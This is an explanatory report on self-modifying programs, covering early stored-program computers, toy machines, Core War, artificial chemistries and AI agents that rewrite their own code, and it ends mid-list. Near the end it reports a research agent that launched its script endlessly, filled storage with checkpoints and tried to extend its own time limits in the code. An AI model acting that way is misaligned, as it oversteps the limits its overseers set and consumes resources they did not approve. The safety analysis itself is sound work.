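# Self-modifying programs: how they fail, and what fixed initial code protects

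## What does it mean for a program to rewrite its own instructions?

A self-modifying program changes its own instructions, either while it is running or by writing the version of itself that will run next. The technique is about as old as the electronic computer. Programmers in the late 1940s needed it for ordinary loops, most later programmers considered it bad practice, and in the 2020s it returned in AI agents that edit their own prompts, notes and code. Such a program can repair or improve itself, but it can also break the code it depends on. A natural precaution is to keep part of the code where the program cannot change it. Judging how well this works requires knowing how a program can modify itself, which depends on how computers store programs.

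### Instructions as numbers

Nearly every modern computer is a stored-program computer: it keeps its instructions in the same kind of memory as the numbers it calculates with. Earlier machines did not. ENIAC, the wartime electronic calculator at the University of Pennsylvania, originally took its instructions from cables and switches that people set by hand. For its planned successor, the EDVAC, the mathematician John von Neumann (1945), in *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*, listed the instructions among the things the machine would have to remember, and found it "tempting to treat the entire memory as one organ". The motive was economy. He expected the data to need a very large memory and the code rather little, according to Haigh, Priestley and Rope, in *Reconsidering the Stored-Program Concept* (2014), so one mechanism for both made a simpler machine. (Von Neumann's name stands alone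 on the draft. The engineers J. Presper Eckert and John Mauchly maintained that the idea was fundamentally theirs.)

When instructions and numbers share a memory, an instruction is a pattern of digits that the machine can either carry out or use as a number in a calculation. EDSAC, a Cambridge computer that ran its first program in May 1949, is a clear example. Wheeler's *The EDSAC Order Code* gives the layout of its 17-digit binary instructions, or "orders": five digits for the operation, one spare, ten for the address of a memory cell, and one for the length of the number to work on. The order T0S means "store the running total in cell 0, then clear the total". Its pattern is 00101 0 0000000000 0, which is 20,480 as a whole number. The program that loaded other programs into EDSAC needed 20,480 as a constant for turning decimal addresses into binary, but had no separate cell for it. Richards's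 *EDSAC Initial Orders and Squares Program* points out that the program reads the number from cell 2, which holds a T0S, and then carries out the contents of the same cell as an order.

An instruction that writes to memory can change another instruction. For example, adding 2 to T31S ("store in cell 31") as a number gives T32S ("store in cell 32"). The step is 2 because the last binary digit encodes the length. Early programmers routinely changed instructions this way because they had little choice. The 1945 EDVAC design had no conditional jump and no means of stepping through a table, and Haigh and colleagues explain that altering the address inside an instruction was the only way to end a loop, take a branch or fetch the next item. Mauchly told a Harvard symposium in 1947 that this ability spared the operator from writing out every successive variation of an instruction.

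Designers soon found better methods than self-modification. They added conditional jumps, and the Manchester Mark 1 introduced an index register, which lets a program step through a table without altering the stored instruction. These changes made programs shorter, faster and easier to debug. Self-modification was then used mainly in systems software, such as the loaders that put other programs into memory, and in software made deliberately hard to read, including malware.

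### A toy machine

A machine much simpler than EDSAC is enough to follow what happens step by step. It has a hundred memory cells, numbered 0 to 99, and each holds a five-digit number. A pointer gives the cell that the machine will execute next, starting at cell 0. The first digit of an instruction stands for the operation, and the remaining digits give cell numbers, two digits each. There are three operations:

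- COPY a b (first digit 1) writes the content of cell a into cell b, over whatever was there. The pointer then moves on by one cell.
- JUMP a (first digit 2) sets the pointer to cell a.
- HALT (first digit 3) stops the machine.

A number that starts with any other digit is not an instruction. If the pointer reaches such a number or runs past cell 99, the machine stops with an error.

Here is a short program that modifies itself and comes to no harm.

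| Cell | Number at the start | Read as | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10400 | COPY 4 0 | 20300 (JUMP 3) |
| 1 | 10506 | COPY 5 6 | 10506 |
| 2 | 20000 | JUMP 0 | 20000 |
| 3 | 30000 | HALT | 30000 |
| 4 | 20300 | JUMP 3 | 20300 |
| 5 | 00077 | data | 00077 |
| 6 | 00000 | data | 00077 |

The machine begins at cell 0, where the instruction COPY 4 0 overwrites itself with the content of cell 4. Cell 0 now holds JUMP 3. The pointer moves to cell 1, which copies the number 77 into cell 6, and then to cell 2, which sends it back to cell 0. This time cell 0 sends the pointer to cell 3, and the machine halts. If the instruction in cell 0 had not changed, the program would have looped through cells 0, 1 and 2 forever.

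The change is harmless because the program no longer needed the instruction it overwrote, the replacement was a valid instruction, and cell 3 held something sensible to jump to. The programmer ensured all three conditions, which COPY does not check.

The example also shows that self-modifying programs are hard to analyse because the listing at the start does not describe the program that is running at the end. Touili and Ye (2019), in *Reachability Analysis of Self Modifying Code*, describe a program with an instruction to push a value onto the stack (a working list of values), held in memory as the two bytes ff 0b. Another instruction replaces the ff with 0c, which in the example is the code for a jump. The push instruction has become a jump to another part of the program, and an analyst who translated only the original bytes would miss it.

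Touili and Ye's remedy is to track the program's "phase", meaning the set of rules in force at a given moment. In their model, every self-modifying program has an equivalent that never modifies itself, but the equivalent can be very large because it has to allow for every set of rules that might be in force. The number of possible sets doubles with each rule, so twenty rules allow about a million. They therefore wrote algorithms that work directly on the self-modifying model. I think it follows that a safety check of the code a program starts with may not cover the code it will later run.

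### Changing code in place, or writing a successor

The toy program changes its code in place by writing over instructions in the memory it is running from. A new instruction takes effect the next time the pointer reaches it. Maurice Wilkes, who led the EDSAC project, used the same method in a program he wrote in June 1949 to print a table of squares. The program prints each number digit by digit, using the powers of ten from 10,000 down to 1, which are stored in cells 35 to 39. In Richards's annotated listing, the instruction in cell 52 starts as A35S, "add the content of cell 35", and the program raises the address in that instruction by one for each digit. When the number is finished, two other instructions put A35S back. Without them, the next number would start from cell 40, just past the last power of ten.

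A program can also leave its running code alone and write a complete new version of itself, called its successor, somewhere else. The successor then takes over. On the toy machine, a program in cells 0 to 20 might write a successor in cells 50 to 70 and finish with JUMP 50. On a present-day computer, it would more likely write the successor to a new file and run it.

Whether a program edits itself in place or builds a separate successor matters most when a change involves several instructions. In-place editing leaves a mixture of old and new code in memory between the first write and the last, and if the instruction pointer reaches that code, the machine runs a program that nobody designed. A successor doesn't have to run until it is complete. The old version also survives until something overwrites it, so there is time to test the new version and, if the change is bad, return to the old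 one, which is called rollback.

*Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI programming agents that update themselves, includes the test in its notation. A(t) is the agent after t rounds of change. An update mechanism uses the agent's recent experience to propose a candidate for A(t+1). If the candidate is accepted, it becomes the agent; otherwise, A(t) stays in use. In this report, the modifier is the part of the system that produces changes, and the evaluator is the part that judges whether to keep them. The evaluator may be part of the program or a process outside it. The survey describes a trade-off in when to adopt a change. Adopting it early makes use of fresh feedback but relies on little evidence, while waiting allows a broader check but delays any benefit.

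### What an AI agent can rewrite

Self-modification is unrestricted when a program can overwrite any of its instructions. The toy machine allows this because COPY can write to any cell, including the one that holds COPY. "Unrestricted" describes what the program can change, and it may change very little in practice.

For an AI agent it takes some care to say what the instructions are. The agent consists of a language model, a network trained to predict text, and a scaffold, the ordinary program code around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Depending on the access its developers grant, an agent may be able to rewrite:

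- its prompts, the written directions that the model reads before and during a task;
- its memory, meaning stored notes and lessons from earlier work, along with any procedures and small tools it has made for later use;
- its scaffold, which decides when to call the model, what to show it and what to do with the answer;
- its weights, the numbers inside the model, which further training changes.

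Zhou and colleagues group prompts, memory and tools together as "assets", and treat the scaffold and the weights as progressively deeper targets for modification. A deeper change can affect more of the agent's decisions and is harder to trace or reverse. They find that commercial products mostly modify assets that people can inspect and scaffolds that people can edit. They exclude cases where an agent repairs a bug in a customer's software, which are easy to confuse with self-modification but leave the agent itself unchanged.

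It seems fair to call prompts and weights instructions in a loose sense, even though prompts are sentences and weights are numbers, because both shape what the agent does next and a bad change to either can persist. One wrong digit can stop the toy machine completely, whereas a language model with a slightly garbled prompt will often do roughly the right thing, so the effects of a bad edit may be less abrupt and are probably harder to notice.

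### Two early forms of fixed code

A running program can change its editable code but not its fixed, or read-only, code. The EDVAC and EDSAC both had fixed parts, but in quite different places.

The EDVAC draft restricted what a program could write into its own instructions. Each memory word had 32 binary digits, one of which marked the word as a number or an instruction. Writing a number into a number cell replaced the whole content, but writing one into an instruction cell replaced only the last 13 digits, which held the address. A program could therefore change where a subtraction found its number, but could not turn the subtraction into a jump. Haigh and colleagues trace this rule to the final sentence of the draft and regard it as deliberate. So the design that historians usually treat as the origin of the stored program did not allow unrestricted self-modification. Later designs dropped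 the rule, including the one from von Neumann's group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton.

Suppose the toy machine follows this rule, so that COPY can change only the last four digits of an instruction. The program in the table now never halts, because its first step turns cell 0 into COPY 3 0 instead of JUMP 3. Putting COPY 4 2 in cell 0 fixes this by changing the address in cell 2, which turns JUMP 0 into JUMP 3. The program then runs through to HALT, so address changes are enough for this job.

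Address changes alone can also cause trouble. If cell 4 held 20100 by mistake, cell 2 would become JUMP 1, and the machine would loop between cells 1 and 2 forever, even though every operation digit was intact. The EDVAC rule preserved each instruction's operation but did not ensure that the program as a whole would still work.

EDSAC had no such rule, and its fixed code was stored outside the memory. *The EDSAC* (1948), an internal Mathematical Laboratory report from the time of construction, explains why. Reading a program from paper tape into memory requires orders that are already in memory. The engineers therefore used uniselectors, rotary switches of the kind used in telephone exchanges, to put a small set of "initial orders" there. Wiring up a full loading routine would have taken too many contacts, so the report proposed that the initial orders should read the rest of the routine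 from tape.

David Wheeler's May 1949 version of the machine's initial code had 31 instructions, called initial orders. When the machine started, the uniselectors copied them into cells 0 to 30, and execution began at cell 0. The orders then changed their own copy in memory. In Richards's listing, the first order overwrites itself, and the main loop later uses cells 0 to 3 as scratch space, which destroys the four orders that began the run. The order in cell 25 stores each incoming order in its place. It starts as T31S, and its address goes up by one each time. Wilkes's squares program fills cells 31 to 122, so once it has loaded, cell 25 holds T123S. After these changes, a jump back to cell 0 would not load a second tape.

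None of this did lasting harm, because EDSAC had no order that could alter the uniselectors, and restarting the machine loaded a fresh copy of their contents. A running program could still overwrite anything in memory, including its loader, so recovery depended on someone being there to restart the machine. Modern systems use descendants of both ideas, with write protection for code in use and clean copies for recovery.

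### Three ways to fail

If nothing limits a program's writes, it can erase the code it needs to keep running or to correct its own mistakes. It can also make a change that causes it to stop or leaves it unable to continue. Its code, copies or running processes can also multiply until memory runs out or some other outside limit stops them.

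## How does a program erase the code it needs?

A single write can destroy a program's essential code. This program for the toy machine does so in its first step.

| Cell | Number at the start | Read as | Number at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10501 | COPY 5 1 | 10501 |
| 1 | 20000 | JUMP 0 | 30000 (HALT) |
| 5 | 30000 | HALT | 30000 |

The COPY in cell 0 writes the HALT from cell 5 over the JUMP 0 in cell 1. The pointer moves to cell 1, and the machine stops. Both instructions are valid and the machine reports no error, because COPY treats cell 1 like any other cell.

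Now suppose that cells 0 and 1 are read-only, and that the machine skips any write to a read-only cell. The COPY has no effect, the jump sends the pointer back to cell 0, and the machine is in exactly the state it started in. It will therefore repeat the same two steps forever. The program survives, but it never changes and never gets anything done. (Protecting cell 0 alone would not have helped, since the damage was to cell 1.)

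A different machine might stop with an error whenever a program tries to write to a read-only cell. The protected program would then last only one step, fewer than the unprotected one. So the effect of read-only code depends partly on how the machine handles a refused write. Real processors can get stuck too. Intel's manual for system programmers warns that if the tables a processor uses to look up regions of memory are in read-only memory, an attempt to update them can put the processor into an indefinite loop. The manual's remedy is to set in advance the one bit that the processor would otherwise write, and to remove any system code that tries to change the tables.

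### Stopping, losing the repair code, and silent corruption

A halt is easy to notice, but other failures are possible. The following program maintains itself. Cell 0 holds COPY 8 1, which refreshes cell 1 from a spare copy in cell 8. Cell 1 holds COPY 6 7, which does the useful work by copying the number 77 from cell 6 to cell 7. Cell 2 holds JUMP 0. Each row below shows a separate case in which an earlier self-modification left one wrong number behind.

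| Cell | Should hold | Now holds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | JUMP 0 | HALT | The machine stops at the end of the pass. |
| 0 | COPY 8 1 | COPY 6 6 | Cell 7 still receives 77, but nothing refreshes cell 1 any more. |
| 8 | COPY 6 7 | COPY 5 7 | Cell 0 installs the wrong instruction in cell 1, and cell 7 receives the 0 in cell 5. |

The halt is permanent without outside help because a stopped program can't run any instruction that would undo the damage. The loss of the repair instruction is also permanent, because none of the remaining instructions writes to cell 0. The program still produces the right answer, so the loss may go unnoticed until a later edit spoils cell 1 and the mistake stays. A larger program might have a second modifier that could rebuild the first. The damage would then become permanent only when the last instruction able to restore the others was gone. Outside help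 might be a person with a backup, or hardware that reloads a fixed copy, as EDSAC's switches did.

Real programs have failed in these ways. EURISKO, a learning program from around 1980, produced a rule that deleted itself, and Gödel Agent, a language-model agent that rewrites its own code, sometimes terminated its own runs. In an older example, described in A. K. Dewdney's 1985 article *A Core War bestiary of viruses, worms and other threats*, Frederick Stahl simulated simple creatures in the memory of an IBM 650. They crawled along, ate nonzero words and copied themselves when they had eaten enough, sometimes with random changes to the code. Stahl gave up after a run in which a mutant that could not reproduce killed the only creature that still could.

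The theory of self-copying machines separates essential code from other code in much the same way. Von Neumann's design from the late 1940s has a part that builds, a part that copies the blueprint and a part that controls both. It can also carry extra modules with other functions. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) points out that random damage to the first three parts produces sterile or lethal variants, while a change confined to an extra module can pass to the offspring as a new function.

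Silent corruption, the last row of the table, is harder to detect but easier to reverse. The repair instruction still works, so it copies the error from the spare copy to the working one. Once the right number is back in cell 8, the next pass fixes everything. But something has to detect the error first, and the toy machine cannot even compare two cells. On a richer machine, a program could keep three copies of itself, as several of Dewdney's readers suggested, so that the running copy can check its instructions against the other two and replace a faulty one. This works well against stray damage but much less well against a deliberate edit that turns out to be a mistake, because if the program makes the same edit to all three copies, they will still match.

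### How small risks add up

Suppose each rewrite independently has probability e of being fatal. The program then survives n rewrites with probability (1 − e)^n.

| Risk per rewrite | Survival after 10 | After 100 | After 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | practically zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

If each rewrite has a 1% chance of destroying the program, its chance of survival drops below one half at the 69th rewrite. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 rewrites, the program needs a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per rewrite. With any constant risk above zero, the chance of survival approaches zero as the rewrites continue, so a program meant to rewrite itself indefinitely must keep lowering that risk.

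It also has to become safer fast enough. If successive rewrites carry independent risks e₁, e₂, e₃ and so on, all below 1, the chance of surviving them all is the product (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)(1 − e₃)…, which stays above zero only if the sum of the risks is finite. Risks of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit. The chance of surviving n rewrites is then 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4…, or 1/(n + 1), which is about 1% after 100 rewrites and keeps falling. Risks of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on have a finite sum, and the chance of survival is just over 50% after 100 rewrites and never drops below 50%.

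Since 1 − x is never more than exp(−x), the chance of surviving every rewrite so far is at most exp(−S), where S is the sum of their risks. This chance goes to zero if S grows without limit. If the whole sum is finite, then from some point on the remaining risks add up to less than one half. The chance that at least one of a set of rewrites is fatal is never more than the sum of their risks, so a program that reaches that point has better than even odds of surviving everything after it. The chance of reaching that point is above zero because only finitely many rewrites come before it.

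Independence between rewrites is a strong assumption. Suppose half of all programs have a modifier that never makes a fatal change, and the other half have one that makes a fatal change in 2% of rewrites. The average risk per rewrite is 1%, as in the table, but about 57% of the programs survive 100 rewrites instead of 37%. All the programs with the safe modifier survive forever, while only 13% of the others survive 100 rewrites. So a failure rate averaged over many programs can be a poor guide to the risk for any one of them.

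An evaluator can lower the risk by rejecting bad changes, but it cannot be right about every possible program. Zhang and colleagues prove this from Rice's theorem, a classical result in computability. If some programs meet a given standard of performance and others do not, no procedure can always tell which do. Even an evaluator that is only right most of the time faces a trade-off between safety and progress. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) considers a gate that accepts or rejects each proposed change. The rates at which it accepts unsafe changes must have a finite sum to keep the total risk bounded, while the rates at which it accepts good changes must have an infinite sum for improvement to continue. The paper proves that these requirements conflict in its model, most strongly when the permitted error rate shrinks like 1/n^p with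 p greater than 1, which it describes as covering every practically relevant risk budget.

*SGM* (2025) describes a system that adopts a change only after a statistical test, and gives a related limit on the expected number of changes it accepts. The idea is that if no test result is more than c times as likely for a good change as for a worthless one, a test that passes worthless changes with probability d passes good ones with probability at most c × d. If the values of d add up to a lifetime budget B, the expected number of accepted changes is at most c × B. With a budget of 2% and c equal to 1,000, that is 20 changes. Gathering more evidence for each new change can lift the limit, because c then grows. Restarting the budget also allows more changes, but it gives up the lifetime guarantee.

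A program can test each rewrite of its essential code more thoroughly than the last, or it can stop rewriting that code at some point. Making the code read-only stops the program before the first rewrite, which eliminates the risk from overwriting it.

### Replacing code while it runs

Replacing faulty essential code in place is dangerous even when the new code is perfect. Suppose cells 0 to 2 of the toy machine hold COPY 50 1, COPY 51 2 and JUMP 0. Cells 50 and 51 hold the new instructions, COPY 6 7 and HALT, which are meant for cells 1 and 2. The first write puts COPY 6 7 into cell 1, overwriting the instruction that would have copied HALT into cell 2. The machine therefore never halts, and loops through a mixture of old and new code forever.

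Swapping the two writes doesn't help. The program now writes HALT to cell 2 first. The instruction in cell 1 then overwrites itself with COPY 6 7, but the pointer moves on to HALT, so COPY 6 7 never runs.

That last write changed the instruction the machine was executing, which is the riskiest place to make a change. Zhang and colleagues show that a program can keep running through such a rewrite only if the new content carries the process on correctly, because that content determines what the machine does next. Modern processors add a further complication by fetching instructions ahead of time, so they may already hold the old version of an instruction that the program has just overwritten. Intel processors support writes that modify instructions already cached or in flight, but the manual sets requirements for how software should make them. A common method is to write the new code as data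 and then jump to it.

Zhang and colleagues give a safe procedure for what they call the kernel, the code that carries out the self-modification. It relies on an entry pointer, a stored number that determines where execution starts. On the toy machine, a JUMP 10 in cell 0 can serve as the entry pointer to an old version in cells 10 to 13. The replacement then goes like this:

1. Install the new code as inactive data. Cells 10 and 11 copy two new instructions into cells 20 and 21, where nothing will execute them yet.
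2. Redirect control. Cell 12 copies JUMP 20 over the JUMP 10 in cell 0, and cell 13 jumps to cell 0, which sends the pointer to the new version.
3. Overwrite the old code. Cells 10 to 13 are now inactive, so the new version can write anything there.

A single write switches the machine from the old version to the new one, so if it restarts at cell 0 at any moment, it will run one complete version or the other.

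The procedure protects against half-finished changes, but it does not check whether the new version works. If cell 20 holds a bad instruction, control still passes to it. Rollback is possible only until the overwriting in the third step, so it makes sense to delay that step until the new version has run for a while.

Erlang, a programming language that lets programs load new code while they run, uses the same sequence. Before release R16, the system halted all other work while it loaded a module. Erlang's *Non-blocking code loading* explains the newer method. The loader prepares the new code separately, copies the tables that running code uses to find other code, and adds the new module to the copy. It then changes one number that determines which set of tables is active, so running code never encounters a half-loaded module. The system rotates between three sets of tables to avoid reusing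 one that something may still be reading.

Even in Erlang, loading new code can terminate a process that is still running old code. According to Erlang's reference manual, the old and current versions of a module can run side by side, and a process moves to the current version only when it makes a call that includes the module's name. If a third version is loaded, the system deletes the oldest and terminates any process still running it.

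### Core War and the Dwarf

Core War, which Dewdney introduced in *Scientific American* in 1984, is a game in which programs try to destroy each other's code and sometimes destroy their own. Two programs start at random positions in a memory of 8,000 cells arranged in a circle. A simulator executes one instruction from each program in turn, and the programs' designers cannot intervene. Under the original rules, a program loses as soon as it reaches a cell that the simulator cannot execute.

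*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) describes much the same game, still typically played with 8,000 cells. Each cell holds one instruction, and any program can read, write or execute any cell. A process ends when it tries to execute an instruction called DAT, for data. The main change since 1984 is that a program can run several processes at once, and loses when the last of them ends.

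The Dwarf is one of Dewdney's own programs. It drops DATs at regular intervals through the memory, in the hope of hitting the opponent. *The beginners' guide to Redcode*, an introduction to the game's programming language, gives a later version with four instructions. Counting cells from the start of the program:

- Cell 0 adds 4 to a number stored in cell 3.
- Cell 1 copies the whole of cell 3 to another cell, as many places beyond cell 3 as that number indicates.
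- Cell 2 jumps back to cell 0.
- Cell 3 is a DAT, which holds the number and also serves as the bomb.

The bombs land on cells 7, 11, 15 and so on. In a memory of 8,000 cells, the 1,999th lands on cell 7,999 and the 2,000th wraps around to cell 3, where it replaces the DAT with an identical copy. The number is then back at zero, and the Dwarf repeats the sequence. The bombs miss the Dwarf's other instructions on every pass only because 8,000 is a multiple of 4.

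| Memory size | Where the 2,000th bomb lands | What happens to the Dwarf |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | Cell 3, the DAT | It carries on unharmed. |
| 8,001 | Cell 2, the jump | It dies on its next instruction. |
| 8,002 | Cell 1, which dropped the bomb | It jumps back, adds 4 and dies at cell 1. |
| 8,003 | Cell 0, the addition | It jumps back and dies at cell 0. |

In general, the bombs eventually hit every cell whose distance from cell 3 is a multiple of the greatest common divisor of the step size and the memory size. The Dwarf's other instructions are one, two and three cells away, so it never bombs itself if that divisor is at least 4. A bigger step is not necessarily safer. With a step of 6 in 8,000 cells, the divisor is only 2, and the 1,333rd bomb hits cell 1. Dewdney's original Dwarf occupied cells 1 to 4 and used a step of 5, dropping its bombs on multiples of 5. That is safe in 8,000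 cells, but in 8,192, another popular size, the 1,639th bomb would hit the instruction that drops the bombs.

So whether the Dwarf destroys itself depends on the memory size, which appears nowhere in its code. Testing could easily miss the problem. In a memory of 8,001 cells, the later version executes 5,998 instructions without harming itself and the 5,999th is fatal, so a trial run of 5,000 instructions would not have revealed it.

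Most Core War programs are fragile in this way. Kumar and colleagues, who used language models to write and modify them, found that small changes in the code can completely change the result of a battle. Purely random edits are worse still, because most of them produce programs that do not work. If every edit to such a program were permanent, the e in the survival formula would be large. In the experiment, a fatal edit did very little harm, because the original stayed in an archive outside the simulated memory and a modified version replaced an archived program only if it scored better.

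Dewdney also proposed a write-protection instruction, PCT, that would block only the next attempt to change a chosen cell. A program of n instructions could protect all its cells in nearly 4n steps, but Dewdney admitted that a Dwarf that wrote to each cell twice would still overwrite it. Two readers, Stephen Peters and Mark Durham, independently found a way to attack with PCT. Their program writes a zero, which the simulator cannot execute, and then protects it. If an opponent later copies itself into that area, the simulator blocks the one write that would have replaced the zero, and the copy fails when execution reaches it. PCT protects whatever a cell contains, including a mistake or a trap. Dewdney left it out of the game for the time being to keep the rules simple.

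## When does a self-rewriting program grow without limit?

The smallest program that grows is the Imp, another of Dewdney's Core War programs. It consists of one instruction, MOV 0 1. Addresses in Core War count from the instruction that contains them, so 0 means "this cell" and 1 means "the next cell". The Imp copies itself into the next cell, the simulator moves on to that cell, and the copy does the same. Because the memory is circular, the Imp eventually returns to its starting cell and, as Karonen explains in the beginners' guide, keeps going round forever.

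If the Imp is alone in a memory of 8,000 cells, it fills the last empty cell at step 7,999. Every later write replaces a MOV 0 1 instruction with an identical one, so the program no longer grows, although it runs forever.

The same trick fails on the toy machine, where addresses are fixed cell numbers. COPY 0 1 in cell 0 copies itself into cell 1, but the copy still means "copy cell 0 to cell 1", so it overwrites itself when it runs. The pointer then moves to cell 2, and if that cell is empty, the machine stops with an error.

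### Longer code, more copies, more processes

The Imp makes thousands of copies of itself but runs as a single process. A program can also grow by adding instructions to itself or by starting more processes. Longer code and extra copies use up memory. Each extra process uses processor time and, on an ordinary computer, some memory.

An eight-instruction program called MICE won the first international Core War tournament, held in Boston in 1986. Dewdney explains in *A program called MICE nibbles its way to victory* that two of the eight instructions form a loop that copies the program to a place about 833 cells away. An instruction called SPL, for "split", then starts a process in the new copy while the original goes back to make another, so the number of processes grows along with the number of copies.

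One of its opponents, CHANG1, contained an Imp factory, which kept starting new Imps. All the processes of a Core War program share its turns, so 1,000 Imps each move 1,000 times more slowly than one. Karonen's two-instruction factory, SPL 0 followed by MOV 0 1, shows the effect. In each round, every process takes one turn and the SPL adds one process. After r rounds there are r + 1 processes, and the program has executed 1 + 2 + … + r instructions, or r(r + 1)/2. Reaching 1,000 processes takes 499,500 instructions. Within the tournament's limit of 15,000 instructions per side, the factory would reach 173 processes.

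Sharing execution time slows the growth but does not stop it. The growth stops when the Imps have circled the memory and overwrite the SPL, or when the simulator reaches its process limit. At that limit, SPL starts no new process and execution continues at the next instruction, so the factory's own process leaves the factory and becomes another Imp.

### How fast doubling fills a memory

Growth per generation is much faster when every copy makes further copies. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated world whose first program has 80 instructions and whose memory usually holds 60,000. Tierra deletes old programs when space runs out. If it never deleted any, and every copy made one new copy per generation, the number of programs would double each generation.

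| Doublings | Copies | Cells needed | Share of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 80 | 0.1% |
| 5 | 32 | 2,560 | 4% |
| 8 | 256 | 20,480 | 34% |
| 9 | 512 | 40,960 | 68% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 81,920 | More than all of it |

Memory has room for 750 copies, so it runs out during the tenth doubling. After five doublings, 96% of it is still free, and someone checking then might see little reason to worry. Buying more memory doesn't help much, because 1,000 times as much would fill during the twentieth doubling.

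How long each doubling takes depends on whether the copies share a processor. If they all share one, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and the number of copies grows only in proportion to the instructions executed. If each copy runs on a separate computer, every doubling can take the same amount of time, and the number of copies then grows exponentially with time.

### Why endless growth needs outside memory

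A program with fixed memory cannot grow forever. If it is also deterministic and closed, it must either halt or repeat itself. "Deterministic" means that its current state determines its next one. "Closed" means that it receives no outside input, such as a keystroke, a network message or the time of day.

A program's state is everything that affects what it does next: the contents of memory, the position of the pointer and any other stored values. If the state fits into m bits, there are at most 2^m possible states. A program that has not halted after 2^m steps has passed through 2^m + 1 states, counting the first, so at least two of them must be the same. The same steps must follow that state each time, so the program loops forever.

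The toy machine has 10^502 possible states, from a hundred five-digit numbers and a hundred pointer positions, so the argument is useless for predicting when a program will repeat. The Imp happens to repeat quickly. In 8,000 cells, it first repeats a state at step 15,999, after filling the memory and going round once more. The argument does limit the size of the program, which can never exceed m bits.

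Random numbers or outside input can prevent the repetition, but they do not add memory. To get more memory, the program needs a larger disk, another computer or a rented server. A Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, has an endless tape, so a program on one can grow forever. The practical question is whether a program can obtain more memory without anyone's approval.

### Growth inside a fixed total

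Even if the total is fixed, some programs can grow at the expense of others. Kruszewski and Mikolov (2021), in *Emergence of Self-Reproducing Metabolisms as Recursive Algorithms in an Artificial Chemistry*, simulated a mixture of tiny programs built from three symbols, S, K and I. Running such a program means rewriting it, one step at a time, by these rules:

- I f becomes f.
- K f g becomes f.
- S f g x becomes f x (g x).

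The rules come from combinatory logic, where K discards g and S copies x. In Kruszewski and Mikolov's version, Combinatory Chemistry, K instead releases g into the surroundings, and S can act only if there is a spare x there to use up. Each rule also releases the symbol that triggered it, so the total number of symbols never changes.

A program can still get longer. Let A be the four-symbol expression S(SI)I. The eight-symbol program AA can absorb two spare copies of A and become the twelve-symbol program A(AA), releasing four loose symbols, so the total stays at 16. A(AA) can then grow in the same way. Another program, built from a different, six-symbol A, absorbs three spare copies of that A and becomes two complete copies of itself.

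The main experiment started with a million loose symbols and ran for 1,000 units of time. Growing programs and self-copying programs both appeared, though neither was in the initial mixture. From about time 200, the parts they needed became scarce. The self-copying program died out, returned at about time 400 for two rounds of copying, and died out again. Kruszewski and Mikolov suggest that the growing programs may cope better with scarcity, because an A(AA) that breaks in two leaves a working AA.

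The conservation rule acted as a memory quota. It held throughout because the simulator enforced it and no program in the mixture could rewrite the simulator.

### Code bloat

Programs can also grow when nobody designed them to. In genetic programming, a system makes random changes to a population of programs, scores the results and keeps the better ones. Over many generations the programs tend to get longer even when their scores have stopped improving, a problem called code bloat.

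One explanation is that useless code protects useful code from random changes. Suppose a program has 20 essential instructions, and breeding changes one instruction at random in each offspring. Every change hits essential code if the program contains nothing else, but only one in ten does if it also contains 180 useless instructions. The padded program therefore has more working offspring, so padding spreads even though it doesn't directly raise a program's score.

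Whether padding protects a program's essential instructions depends on how the changes happen. If every instruction independently had a 1% chance of changing, all 20 essential ones would have about an 82% chance of staying unchanged, however much padding surrounded them. Padding might still accumulate for other reasons. For instance, there are usually far more long programs than short ones that do the same job, so random changes tend to lead to the long ones.

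The usual remedies are to cap a program's length or to lower its score for being long. Both rules are part of the breeding system, which the evolving programs cannot edit.

### The script that launched itself

In 2024 a language-model agent caused runaway growth on a real computer. The AI Scientist, built by the company Sakana AI with university researchers, came up with research ideas, edited and ran code to test them, and wrote papers about the results. *The AI Scientist* (2024) reports that in one run the agent added a system call to its experiment file that launched the file again. The script was, in Sakana AI's words, "endlessly calling itself", and the number of Python processes grew out of control until someone intervened.

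In another run, the system changed the code so that it saved a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model in training, after every update. The checkpoints took up nearly a terabyte. When some experiments exceeded their time limit, the system tried to extend the limit in the code instead of making the experiments faster.

This was fairly mild self-modification, because editing the experiment file was part of the system's job and the scaffold that ran the file was a separate program. The growth could also have been faster. A script that launches itself once adds one process per launch, but one that launches itself twice doubles the number of new processes each time.

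The developers had used very little sandboxing, or isolation of the code from the rest of the computer. They recommended running the system in a container, a closed-off environment with its own files, and limiting its storage. They also advised blocking internet access except to Semantic Scholar, a search engine for research papers. A storage limit would have capped the space the checkpoints used. Controlling the multiplying processes requires a limit on processes or memory, which a container can enforce if someone sets one.

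### When a learning program outgrows its data

A program that learns from examples can become too large for its data long before it runs out of memory. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) describes a "utility-learning tension" in agents that change how they learn. An edit may raise the agent's utility (its internal measure of success) on the evidence it has while undermining the conditions for reliable learning.

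One example is an agent that sorts points on a line into two groups by the sign of a polynomial, and can raise the polynomial's degree. A polynomial of degree d can divide any d + 1 points in every possible way, so with ten examples and degree 9, the agent can match all 1,024 ways of labelling them. A perfect score on those ten was certain in advance, so it is no evidence of how well the agent will label an eleventh. Yet no increase in degree made the best available fit worse, and many probably improved it.

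The VC dimension of a set of predictors, a standard measure of its capacity, is the largest number of points that the set can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that reliable learning is possible if and only if the set of all predictors an agent could reach through its own edits has a finite VC dimension. Learning is reliable if, for any margin of error and any level of confidence short of certainty, some number of examples is enough to get within that margin of the best predictor in the set with that confidence, whatever distribution the data come from.

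Limiting capacity at each step is not enough. A set with a single predictor has a VC dimension of 0, but an agent that moves through infinitely many such sets may reach predictors that together have infinite VC dimension.

The theorem assumes that:

- the examples are independent draws from one unchanging distribution;
- the error on any one example is bounded;
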